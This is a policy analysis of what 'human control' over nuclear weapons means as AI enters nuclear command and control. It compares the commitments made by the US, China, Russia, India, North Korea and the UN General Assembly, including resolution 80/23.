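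The more realistic danger is that a model gives escalatory advice and a tired or frightened person follows it. Games between models cannot measure that danger because they leave out the person. Participants in the Washington meeting wanted evaluators to test people and software together. For nuclear command, that would mean putting trained officers through simulated alarms with an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong.

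## What human control over nuclear weapons can mean

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). They have not agreed on which parts of the chain from warning to launch a person must control, or on what the person must do there for it to count as control.

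### Terms from the debate on autonomous weapons

Diplomats discussing nuclear weapons took most of their vocabulary from the debate on autonomous weapons. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Su and colleagues describe how those talks shaped the nuclear debate. At the talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that people should keep significant control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets.

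The main terms differ in what they demand of a person:

- With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. The Pentagon's 2012 definition requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets".
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own unless a person stops it. If that person is distracted or unsure, the attack goes ahead.
- Meaningful human control sets a standard for the person's role. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines it as supervision by an operator with adequate awareness, room to decide and the capacity to intervene.
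- Oversight is looser. People set limits for a system, monitor it and can correct it or shut it down, but they need not approve each action.
- Judgement means that a person weighs the facts and the consequences, possibly long before a weapon acts. US policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Supporters of this wording object that "in the loop" suggests constant contact with a weapon from launch to impact, which is rarely possible.

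None of these terms specifies which person is in control. The US Congress did address this in a 1980s law on strategic missile defences, which required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" (Depp and Scharre, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*).

The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems has since combined two of the terms. Its *Rolling text* (December 2025), a provisional draft, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time. In November 2026, the treaty's members gave the GGE two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding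 whether it would be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*).

The debate on autonomous weapons is mainly about who makes the final choice to attack, but there is little dispute that a human should make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, knows of no serious proposal to give that decision to a computer. Governments disagree, or say nothing, about the steps before and after the launch decision.

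### Three scopes of a promise

A state can promise human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, over all actions critical to informing and executing that decision, or over the whole of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Diplomatic texts contain all three versions.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is the narrowest meaning of the term. A rule that covers only this decision forbids software from ordering a nuclear strike by itself, but it lets a state automate the analysis of warnings, the advice to the leader, target selection and the transmission of orders.

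Even this rule doesn't specify when the decision to strike happens. Launching a ballistic missile is a decision to strike, because nobody can call it back. Depp and Scharre point out that a nuclear-armed drone could patrol and return, so a person could launch one without deciding to strike. Human control over a strike would then depend on the drone's radio links and software. In 2017, the US Army lost contact with a small unarmed drone, which flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver.

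The United States, Britain and France used broader language in 2022, promising human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Under this commitment, AI may assist people in steps such as judging whether an alarm is real or authenticating a launch order, but may not replace them. The commitment does not restrict AI in maintenance, logistics or training. How much it covers depends on the word "critical", which governments have yet to define. Depp and Scharre ask whether it covers only the actions immediately around the president or also those further down the chain, and whether officers must see the underlying data or only the software's conclusion.

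The broadest version of human control appears in the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear-weapon states to keep all nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI under human control and oversight. A rule this broad also covers routine work, such as predicting when a part will fail. It allows AI anywhere in the system, but only under human supervision.

A promise of human control over all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) can require less of people at each step than a promise that covers only critical actions. Nobody could approve every message that software reroutes around a damaged cable, so for most NC3 functions control has to mean oversight. A government could keep the broader promise by having people monitor a warning system, whereas a strict critical-actions rule would require an officer to make their own assessment. In *Artificial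 Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguishes decision-making from the systems that support it and expects AI to play a growing part in both.

### Five cases

The table applies each rule to five hypothetical cases.

| Case | Decision only | Critical actions | Whole of NC3 |
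|---|---|---|---|
| An AI warning system raises an alarm and an officer confirms it in two minutes | Permitted | Permitted, if a quick confirmation counts as control | Permitted, if the officer can overrule the software |
| A language model writes the only briefing a leader reads | Permitted | Forbidden on a strict reading | Forbidden unless someone supervises the model |
| Software selects nuclear targets and a person approves the list | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted with supervision |
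| A pre-authorised system fires if an attack destroys the command | Disputed | Forbidden on a strict reading | Forbidden if the system uses AI |
| A conventional AI weapon strikes an opponent's NC3 unprompted | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A false alarm in the United States in November 1979 shows what can go wrong with quick confirmation. It happened because a training tape ended up in an operational warning computer. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would generate, so Lin concludes that an AI combining those data would almost certainly have reported an attack. An officer who confirmed the alarm by reading the same screen would have made the same mistake. The officers on duty instead checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing.

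The briefing is the clearest case in which a state could keep its promise to the letter while its leader loses control. Lin imagines a chain with no people in it that starts with sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to the leader. The leader is technically in the loop but has no other information to base a decision on. Small choices of wording would matter a great deal, as in Depp and Scharre's example of software that has learned to recognise a missile being fuelled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, but if it reports "preparing to launch", the output already includes a conclusion. A critical-actions rule ought to exclude a briefing that no person helped to write, but a government could still argue that the officer who delivered it was involved.

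Under the Pentagon's definition, a human in the loop must both select targets and authorise the attack, so a person who approves a target list made by software only authorises the attack. That definition was written for conventional weapons, and Lin finds it unclear whether the nuclear "loop" includes targeting at all. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, would resolve this by keeping AI out of target selection, both in war plans and for new targets during a nuclear war.

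Leaders who switch on a pre-authorised system approve a response to an imagined attack. Supporters can call that the leaders' decision, but software would judge whether the real situation matched the imagined one. Depp and Scharre think current US policy appears to rule out such a system, and they want Washington to say so explicitly. Perimeter, as former Soviet officers described it, would pass even a strict test of having a human in the loop, because a small crew in a bunker makes the final choice. Most promises are worded in a way that would allow a junior officer to make that choice. A promise limited to AI also would not cover a system built from timers and switches.

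The strike on an opponent's NC3 falls outside all three rules because it doesn't involve the attacker's nuclear forces. Lin's example is an AI authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons but may also serve nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) likewise treats autonomous weapons as a separate path to nuclear escalation.

The CCW experts' draft might not help either. Its main purpose is to protect civilians, so it would confine autonomous weapons to military objects, which include early-warning radars. According to Su and colleagues, Ukrainian drones with AI guidance have already damaged Russian early-warning radar sites. Ukrainian planners presumably chose those targets, so the attacks are less extreme than the hypothetical case.

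### Conditions for real control

The words "human control" say little about whether a person could stop a mistake. Five conditions, which draw on the CCW draft and on accidents with automated systems, would give an inspector or a parliamentary committee something to check:

- Time: procedures reserve a minimum interval between the software's output and any action, and records of exercises show that people can complete their checks within it.
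- Independent information: the person has at least one source that has not passed through the same software, such as raw sensor data or a direct line to a radar site.
- Power to refuse: nothing happens until the person acts, and officers who reject the software's output in good faith suffer no penalty.
- Training: crews regularly face simulated alarms in which the software is wrong, and examiners record how many errors they catch.
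- Accountability: a named person answers for each step, and logs allow investigators to reconstruct what that person saw and did.

The power to refuse applies to the machine's output and does not let an officer reject a valid order from the president. Whether one person should have the authority to order a nuclear strike is a separate dispute about which humans are in control.

Training records should count the real attacks that crews dismiss as well as the false alarms they accept, because an officer who rejected every alarm would otherwise have a perfect record. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that too little trust in AI can distort decisions as much as too much trust can. She also fears that the speed of AI could turn operators into observers. Depp and Scharre think it is unrealistic to expect someone to watch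 a machine for hours and then suddenly spot its error and take over. Exercises therefore need to give people regular work, such as making their own assessment before they see the software's.

| Case | Time | Independent information | Power to refuse | Training | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute alarm | Barely | Only with access to raw data | Yes, if the alarm stops without approval | Depends on the exercises | Yes, with a named officer |
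| Only briefing | Depends on the crisis | No | Yes, but with little basis for using it | Leader would need practice with faulty briefings | For the decision, but not for the briefing |
| Approved target list | Ample in peacetime | Yes, if analysts keep their own files | Yes | Depends on the exercises | Yes, if the approver signs |
| Pre-authorised system | Only before activation | No | No, once command is gone | No use after activation | Only for those who switched it on |
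| Strike on NC3 | Only before release | No | No, unless someone can abort it | Only for the commander who releases it | Yes, for that commander |

An officer who has two minutes to confirm a satellite alarm must do so before there is a radar track to consult. The raw infrared data and the officer's knowledge of the political situation may help. The Irregular Warfare Center, in a commentary on the Petrov alarm, describes the traditional lesson as protecting the time between alert and action. If a state plans to launch on warning, however, each minute spent checking leaves its leader one minute less to decide.

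How much control a person can have therefore depends on the state's weapons and plans as well as its software. Lin gives the example of a state that gives up its silo-based missiles. It would no longer need to fire them before an attack arrived, so a false alarm would be less dangerous, whether or not AI caused it. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles.

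Some of the other failures are easier to fix. A government could require people to write a second briefing from the original reports, and have a named official sign both. Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of a "dual algorithm" rule, under which two AI systems with different designs and training data would have to agree. That would catch some errors, though the same false sensor data could still mislead both systems. Human control over the target list is strong when analysts have months to review it, but much weaker if the software rewrites it during a war.

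Adding a crew to the pre-authorised system restores the power to refuse but little else, because the crew receives authority when it has lost contact with everyone who could tell it what has happened. Before releasing the conventional weapon, commanders could apply the CCW draft's limits on targets and area, and exclude known warning radars and nuclear command posts. They would first have to know which of an opponent's installations serve its nuclear forces.

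### Is a human in the loop enough?

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises of human control offer little protection against accidental war. Even when a human makes the final decision, a leader can make a mistake because of false information, an error can pass unnoticed through several connected systems, and operators can trust the software too much. They propose that states instead agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, as American regulators did for serious accidents at nuclear power plants. Their example is a risk below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state could choose its own mix of people and machines as long as it stayed under the limit.

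To estimate the risk, engineers would draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails. Suppose that software invents an attack once a year. An automatic backup misses 1 in 100 of these errors, officers miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and the leader orders a launch in 1 of every 1,000 cases that get through:

1 per year × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000,000 per year

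Now suppose that the officers see only the software's own display and miss half of the errors. The risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000 per year, with the same number of people in the loop. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why the quality of the human check matters more than its existence.

The proposal's weakness is that nobody could measure such a small risk directly, just as testers could not prove that warning software almost never fails. Engineers would have to multiply estimates for the separate parts, and they would greatly underestimate the risk if they overlooked a fault common to several safeguards. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise alone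 guarantees.

Supporters of the promise can reply that it was never meant to be sufficient. A ban on machines launching nuclear weapons removes one catastrophic possibility, and leaders can state it in a sentence. Kimball calls the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". He would add physical barriers between AI used for early warning and the equipment that launches weapons. These would prevent the software from firing a missile directly, but a leader could still receive a false briefing.

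Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. Su and colleagues report that these officials have said in closed meetings that emphasizing human control may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons appear legitimate. Better software or stricter checks would not answer this objection. A numerical limit might strengthen it, since states would be agreeing on an acceptable chance of an accidental launch.

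### Can vague wording help states agree?

Nuclear-armed states have different weapons, doctrines and command systems, and none wants to reveal exactly which functions it automates. A loosely defined phrase lets them agree on a minimum now and argue about the details later. Lin defends "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" even without firm definitions, because they at least direct attention to what people are supposed to do. The talks on autonomous weapons offer some support for this approach. In a 2025 working paper for the CCW, a group of delegations noted growing convergence around "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves much of the interpretation to each government.

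Vague terms can also prevent agreement. Russia told the UN in 2024 that it opposed "meaningful human control" and similar phrases in international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. Even if states accept a vague phrase, each can declare that its existing practice complies, and its rivals learn nothing from the declaration. The promised argument about details may never happen. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

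Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), cares less about which term states choose than about how they describe the control required. It therefore objected when the experts dropped a demand that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. Russia had opposed much the same words, so the experts may have removed them partly to reach consensus.

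States could also ban specific practices without defining "control". Depp and Scharre, for example, want the United States to renounce automated retaliation systems and nuclear weapons on recoverable drones. This approach works less well for the two-minute alarm and the leader's briefing, because whether a person is in control there depends on procedures and displays that governments keep secret.

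## What nuclear-armed states have promised

Governments have stated their positions on AI and nuclear weapons in speeches, policy papers, summit statements and, in the United States, a statute. No treaty covers the subject, so nearly everything they have promised each other is a political commitment.

### What a political commitment does

A government that makes a political commitment tells others what to expect of it. If ministers turn the commitment into orders and requirements for new equipment, it also guides the state's own forces. For example, an officer specifying a warning display can cite the commitment when a contractor proposes to drop a manual check. If the government breaks the commitment, other states can quote it when they object.

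Such a promise lacks the safeguards of New START, the expired treaty on US and Russian strategic forces. The treaty defined what counted as a deployed warhead, gave each side inspection rights, set up a commission to settle disputes, and required three months' notice of withdrawal. A government can abandon a political commitment at any time without telling anyone, and outsiders may not notice if the commitment concerns software.

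A unilateral statement can create a legal duty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had bound itself to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had publicly said it would, intending to be bound. But they had announced a specific act, the end of a series of tests. A government that "affirms the need" for human control is making a vaguer statement, which a court would be unlikely to treat as legally binding.

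### The commitments compared

| State | Date | Words | Scope | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Since 2013 | Calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons in general | National position |
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | The weapons as a whole | National policy |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Critical actions | Political commitment |
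| North Korea | September 2022 | If an attack endangers the command system, a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" | Retaliation | National law |
| United States | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Critical actions | Executive policy |
| United States, China | 16 November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision only | Political commitment |
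| Russia | November 2024 | The president decides on nuclear use | Who decides, with no mention of AI | Presidential decree |
| United States | December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by ..." | Mainly execution | Statute (statement of policy) |
| India | 19 October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Decision only | Political commitment |
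| United States, China | 19 November 2026 | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (a US official's account) | Military decisions in general | Oral understanding |

Israel is not in the table because it has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons and so cannot easily make a public promise about who controls them.

### The United States, Britain and France

The United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly promised to maintain human control in *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2022 review conference. They described this as consistent with their long-standing policy, so by their own account they made no concession. But the promise covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons, which goes further than anything China, Russia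 or India has said jointly or at the UN about nuclear command.

In its own defence AI strategy, Britain promises political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", which suggests control by an elected leader rather than by any human. That wording still leaves room for instructions written in advance. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. People would open the letters and carry out the orders, but the prime minister who wrote them may already be dead.

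The US promise rests on several documents, some more binding than others. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and a framework that Joe Biden's White House issued in October 2024 are both executive policy, which a later president can replace. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from the same critical actions. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and told officials to review the policies that had followed from it.

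The statute is harder to undo, because only Congress can repeal it. It is a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, under which AI "should not" compromise, among other things, the functioning of weapons or the validation of orders. Its principle of positive human action applies to carrying out the president's decision, but it has no matching principle for the warning and advice that come before the decision, which the posture review covers. If a president dropped the review's language, the remaining law would do little to stop software from writing the only briefing the president reads.

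Some members of Congress have wanted a stricter rule. A 2023 bill would have barred federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had passed neither by late November, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026).

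### China and the Biden–Xi statement

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement carries unusual weight because two nuclear rivals each put the commitment in writing.

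The sentence about nuclear weapons does not mention AI, so taken literally, it rules out handing the decision to any machine, even one built from timers and switches. The sentences before and after it do mention AI, and in the second of these, both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

This commitment was easier for China to make than a wider one would have been. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so under its declared policy it would decide whether to use them only after an attack. It had also long resisted talks on its nuclear forces. American and Chinese officials had discussed nuclear arms in November 2023 and AI in May 2024, but the nuclear talks stalled and the AI talks apparently did not cover nuclear decisions. The two presidents did not set up a group of officials to work out what their sentence meant.

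Chinese officials have since spoken about weapons more broadly. Earlier in 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, said that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", and he criticised letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" (TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*). The second phrase also covers decision support. But Jiang was criticising the Pentagon over reports that it had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI, and he did not say how much influence would be excessive.

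### Russia and the five-power talks

Russia's current nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president but does not address what software may do before that decision. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have accepted that people should keep control but have wanted each state to choose its own methods. A promise on those terms would not require Russia to change or explain Perimeter, its system for retaliating after the loss of its leadership.

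The United States has tried to get a clearer statement from Russia and China. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, invited both to match the Western promise and said such a statement would be welcome among the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states. China's answer six months later covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The P5 could build on their joint statement of January 2022, in which their leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (White House, *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races*, 2022). They also said that each would strengthen its measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A launch caused by faulty software would be an unintended use, so the five could discuss AI under that heading without first agreeing on a definition of human control.

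Less than eight weeks after that statement, Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin then ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. The P5 have since met mainly at the level of officials and experts.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

Manish Tewari, an opposition member of parliament, delivered India's national statement to the General Assembly's First Committee on 19 October 2026. He said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that India supports the principle that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons (The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*).

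Some press reports made this sound stronger than it was. News India Times ran the headline *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), but the sentences it quotes from Tewari do not include the phrase "human-in-the-loop". He spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which he said humans "should" take.

Tewari also said that India was ready to turn "these undertakings" into multilateral legal arrangements. The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* quotes a longer passage, in which that offer follows India's pledges not to use nuclear weapons first or against states without them. He did not extend the offer to the principle on AI. India's other proposals may matter just as much for guarding against software errors. Since 1998, it has sponsored a resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert, which would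 give leaders more time to check a warning.

Pakistan's record is longer but mostly concerns conventional weapons. In 2013 it became the first state to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Such a ban would not necessarily cover a warning system that misleads the people in charge. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that AI shortens the time for decisions and makes force easier to use, citing that year's fighting with India.

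North Korea has gone in the opposite direction. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but it also provides for an automatic and immediate strike, following a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the command system. The law leaves unclear whether officers would carry out standing orders without waiting for Kim or equipment would trigger the launch. North Korea has a clear motive for leaving its enemies unsure, since it wants them to believe that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

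### The Shenzhen meetings

On 19 November 2026 Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and then met Xi and Putin together. The second meeting produced a written declaration. That day the White House published it as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and Xinhua published it as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

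None of the declaration's four points mentions AI. The first three concern UN reform, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials before international courts. In the fourth, the leaders repeated the 2022 sentence about nuclear war and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The three countries gave no date or agenda for this dialogue and announced no negotiations on reducing arsenals, which China has consistently refused to join. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the sentence on nuclear war positive but said "we need much more than rhetoric", according to The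 Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The fourth point would not prevent officials from discussing AI as a nuclear risk. The three countries would start from very different positions, since only the United States, of the three, has promised human control over all critical actions. Britain and France have made the same promise but would not take part in the discussions.

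The understanding on AI came from the separate meeting between Trump and Xi, and the public knows about it mainly from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who accompanied Trump. Bessent described it on the television channel CNBC on 20 November, using "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him at length, and his wording shifted during the interview:

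- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

If the understanding applies to any military decision, it could cover a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, but if it applies only to major operations, it exempts that gun and many attacks by individual drones. A nuclear strike would count as a major military action under any sensible reading. But Bessent required only that a human be involved, whereas the 2024 statement used the stronger word "control". An officer who spends two minutes confirming an alarm would meet Bessent's requirement.

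Bessent did not single out nuclear weapons in his remarks on AI. As Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported, he did say the leaders had held a "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear arsenals, but he presented that as a separate subject.

China's published account is consistent with Bessent's description but supports only part of it. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi was speaking about AI in general, and the account does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed to anything on the subject.

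Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", without listing them. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two governments' September agreement to open a channel for AI incidents does appear in a White House fact sheet.

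The lack of a common text matters because Washington and Beijing have recently read the same words differently. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments said they had agreed on stability. *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares their summaries and finds that they meant different things by it. For the Shenzhen understanding, there are no two versions of the same sentence to compare.

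### Do the promises make a difference?

Sceptics say that a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons changes nothing and gives rivals very little information, because leaders would keep control anyway. Leaders who let a machine decide would give up their greatest power, and generals do not want to be bypassed.

A state's promise to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons is weak evidence that it does so, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival keeps people in control. If 95% of states that keep people in control would make the promise, and 90% of other states would too, hearing it raises the estimate only to 81%. A more demanding gesture would be stronger evidence. If half of the states that keep people in control would let foreign officers observe a launch exercise, and only 5% of other states would, an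 invitation would raise the estimate from 80% to 98%.

Nuclear-armed states have made similar promises before. In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, pointed out that crews could restore the old targets within seconds, and neither side could check what the other had loaded into its guidance computers. The pledge has lasted for decades, partly because it requires so little of the states that made it, and the P5 repeated it in 2022.

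But a leader who fears a decapitating strike may want retaliation that does not depend on him, contrary to the sceptics' premise. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system, and North Korea has written automatic retaliation into law. A promise to leave the decision to people would rule out an option that such leaders might want.

The premise is also much weaker for the steps before the decision. A president would notice if software took away the power to launch, but might not notice if it left reports out of a briefing. Self-interest therefore protects human control over the launch decision, which the narrow promises cover, better than human control over warning and advice, which only the wider promises cover. On this reasoning, the Western commitment of 2022 is more useful than the Biden–Xi statement, provided the three governments say which actions are critical.

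Supporters of political commitments argue that they constrain later governments, and some commitments have outlasted the governments that made them. India has observed a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests since 1998, through several changes of government. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced parallel withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, and the two countries removed thousands of them from service without a treaty. American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its commitments, and because the leaders had arranged no inspections, the two countries had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

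These cases are only partly comparable to a promise about AI. Seismometers around the world would register an Indian test, so breaking the moratorium would have immediate political consequences, but nobody would see a software update in a command bunker. In 1991, leaders also told their forces exactly what to do, and commanders could count the weapons they withdrew, whereas a promise of "human control" gives commanders much less specific guidance.

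Supporters also expect a shared promise to lead to technical talks. The public record shows no such talks resulting from the Biden–Xi statement in the two years since Lima. But Trump, who rejects much of Biden's approach to AI, evidently thought a similar understanding with Xi was worth having, and his Treasury secretary presented it as one of the trip's main achievements. This is modest evidence that the expectation can outlast a change of government, though an unwritten version is easier to forget.

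Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that such talks might define which decisions must stay with people and develop scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without defined limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that specialists still lack concrete scenarios. Officials could discuss invented ones without disclosing how their own systems work.

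The three governments that promised a dialogue in Shenzhen could begin by asking Russia to endorse the sentence that the United States and China published in 2024. If the sceptics are right, Russia would give up almost nothing by accepting, and its acceptance would reassure nobody. A refusal would be more informative, lowering the estimated probability that Russia keeps people in control from 80% to 67% under the invented figures above. But Russia objects to undefined terms, and a government that keeps people in control might also give that reason for refusing, so a refusal would be harder to interpret.

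## The General Assembly's demand for human control: resolution 80/23

Most public promises about AI and nuclear weapons have come from the states that own the weapons. On 1 December 2025, a majority of the world's governments made a demand of their own by adopting resolution 80/23 in the UN General Assembly. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command.

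### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Under the UN Charter, the Assembly may discuss disarmament and make recommendations, but it cannot bind states except on a few internal matters such as the UN budget. This is true even when a resolution "demands" action. In March 2022 the Assembly demanded that Russia stop using force against Ukraine, and Russia continued the war. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto them.

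A resolution can still contribute to customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe the law requires them to. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that resolutions can be evidence of this belief. But it found that a series of Assembly resolutions declaring nuclear weapons illegal did not establish the belief, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. A court would probably reach the same conclusion about resolution 80/23, since no state that operates a nuclear command system supported it.

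The Assembly has more influence over procedure. It can commission reports, set up expert groups and open treaty negotiations, as it did in December 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Resolution 80/23 did none of these things. Mexico's delegate said the draft would create no new process and have no budgetary cost, according to an automatically generated transcript (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the UN's cash shortage forced delegations that autumn to weigh the expense of each proposal. A resolution with no budgetary cost was easier to support, but it gave nobody in the UN secretariat the job of reporting on how states responded.

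### The text, clause by clause

The official text of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has nine preambular paragraphs giving reasons and four operative paragraphs stating what the Assembly wants.

In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The demand covers all such systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it applies to older automation as well as to AI. But the Assembly does not say to whom the demand is addressed or define control or oversight, so a government can claim that its current arrangements already comply.

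In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states "that have not yet done so" to publish policies and doctrines that commit them to keeping NC3 systems that use AI under human control and oversight, and to ensuring that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The policies should also put these commitments into practice. A state could, for example, publish a rule requiring an officer to check raw sensor data before a warning reaches the leader. The Assembly then asks these states to inform relevant forums about their measures, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

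"Nuclear-weapon states" is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's term for the five that it recognises. On that reading, the request for doctrine does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, although North Korea has written automatic retaliation into law. It is also unclear which of the five still have something to publish. The United States, the United Kingdom and France can cite their 2022 promise of human control over all critical actions. They would find it harder to show that they have put it into practice, because they have never said publicly which actions are critical.

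In paragraph 3 the Assembly stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures. It leaves this work to the existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums, without saying which of them should begin or by when. Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it did not set out the follow-up in concrete terms.

Paragraph 4 put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's 81st session, in autumn 2026. It was the only operative paragraph sure to have an effect, because the Assembly sets its own agenda.

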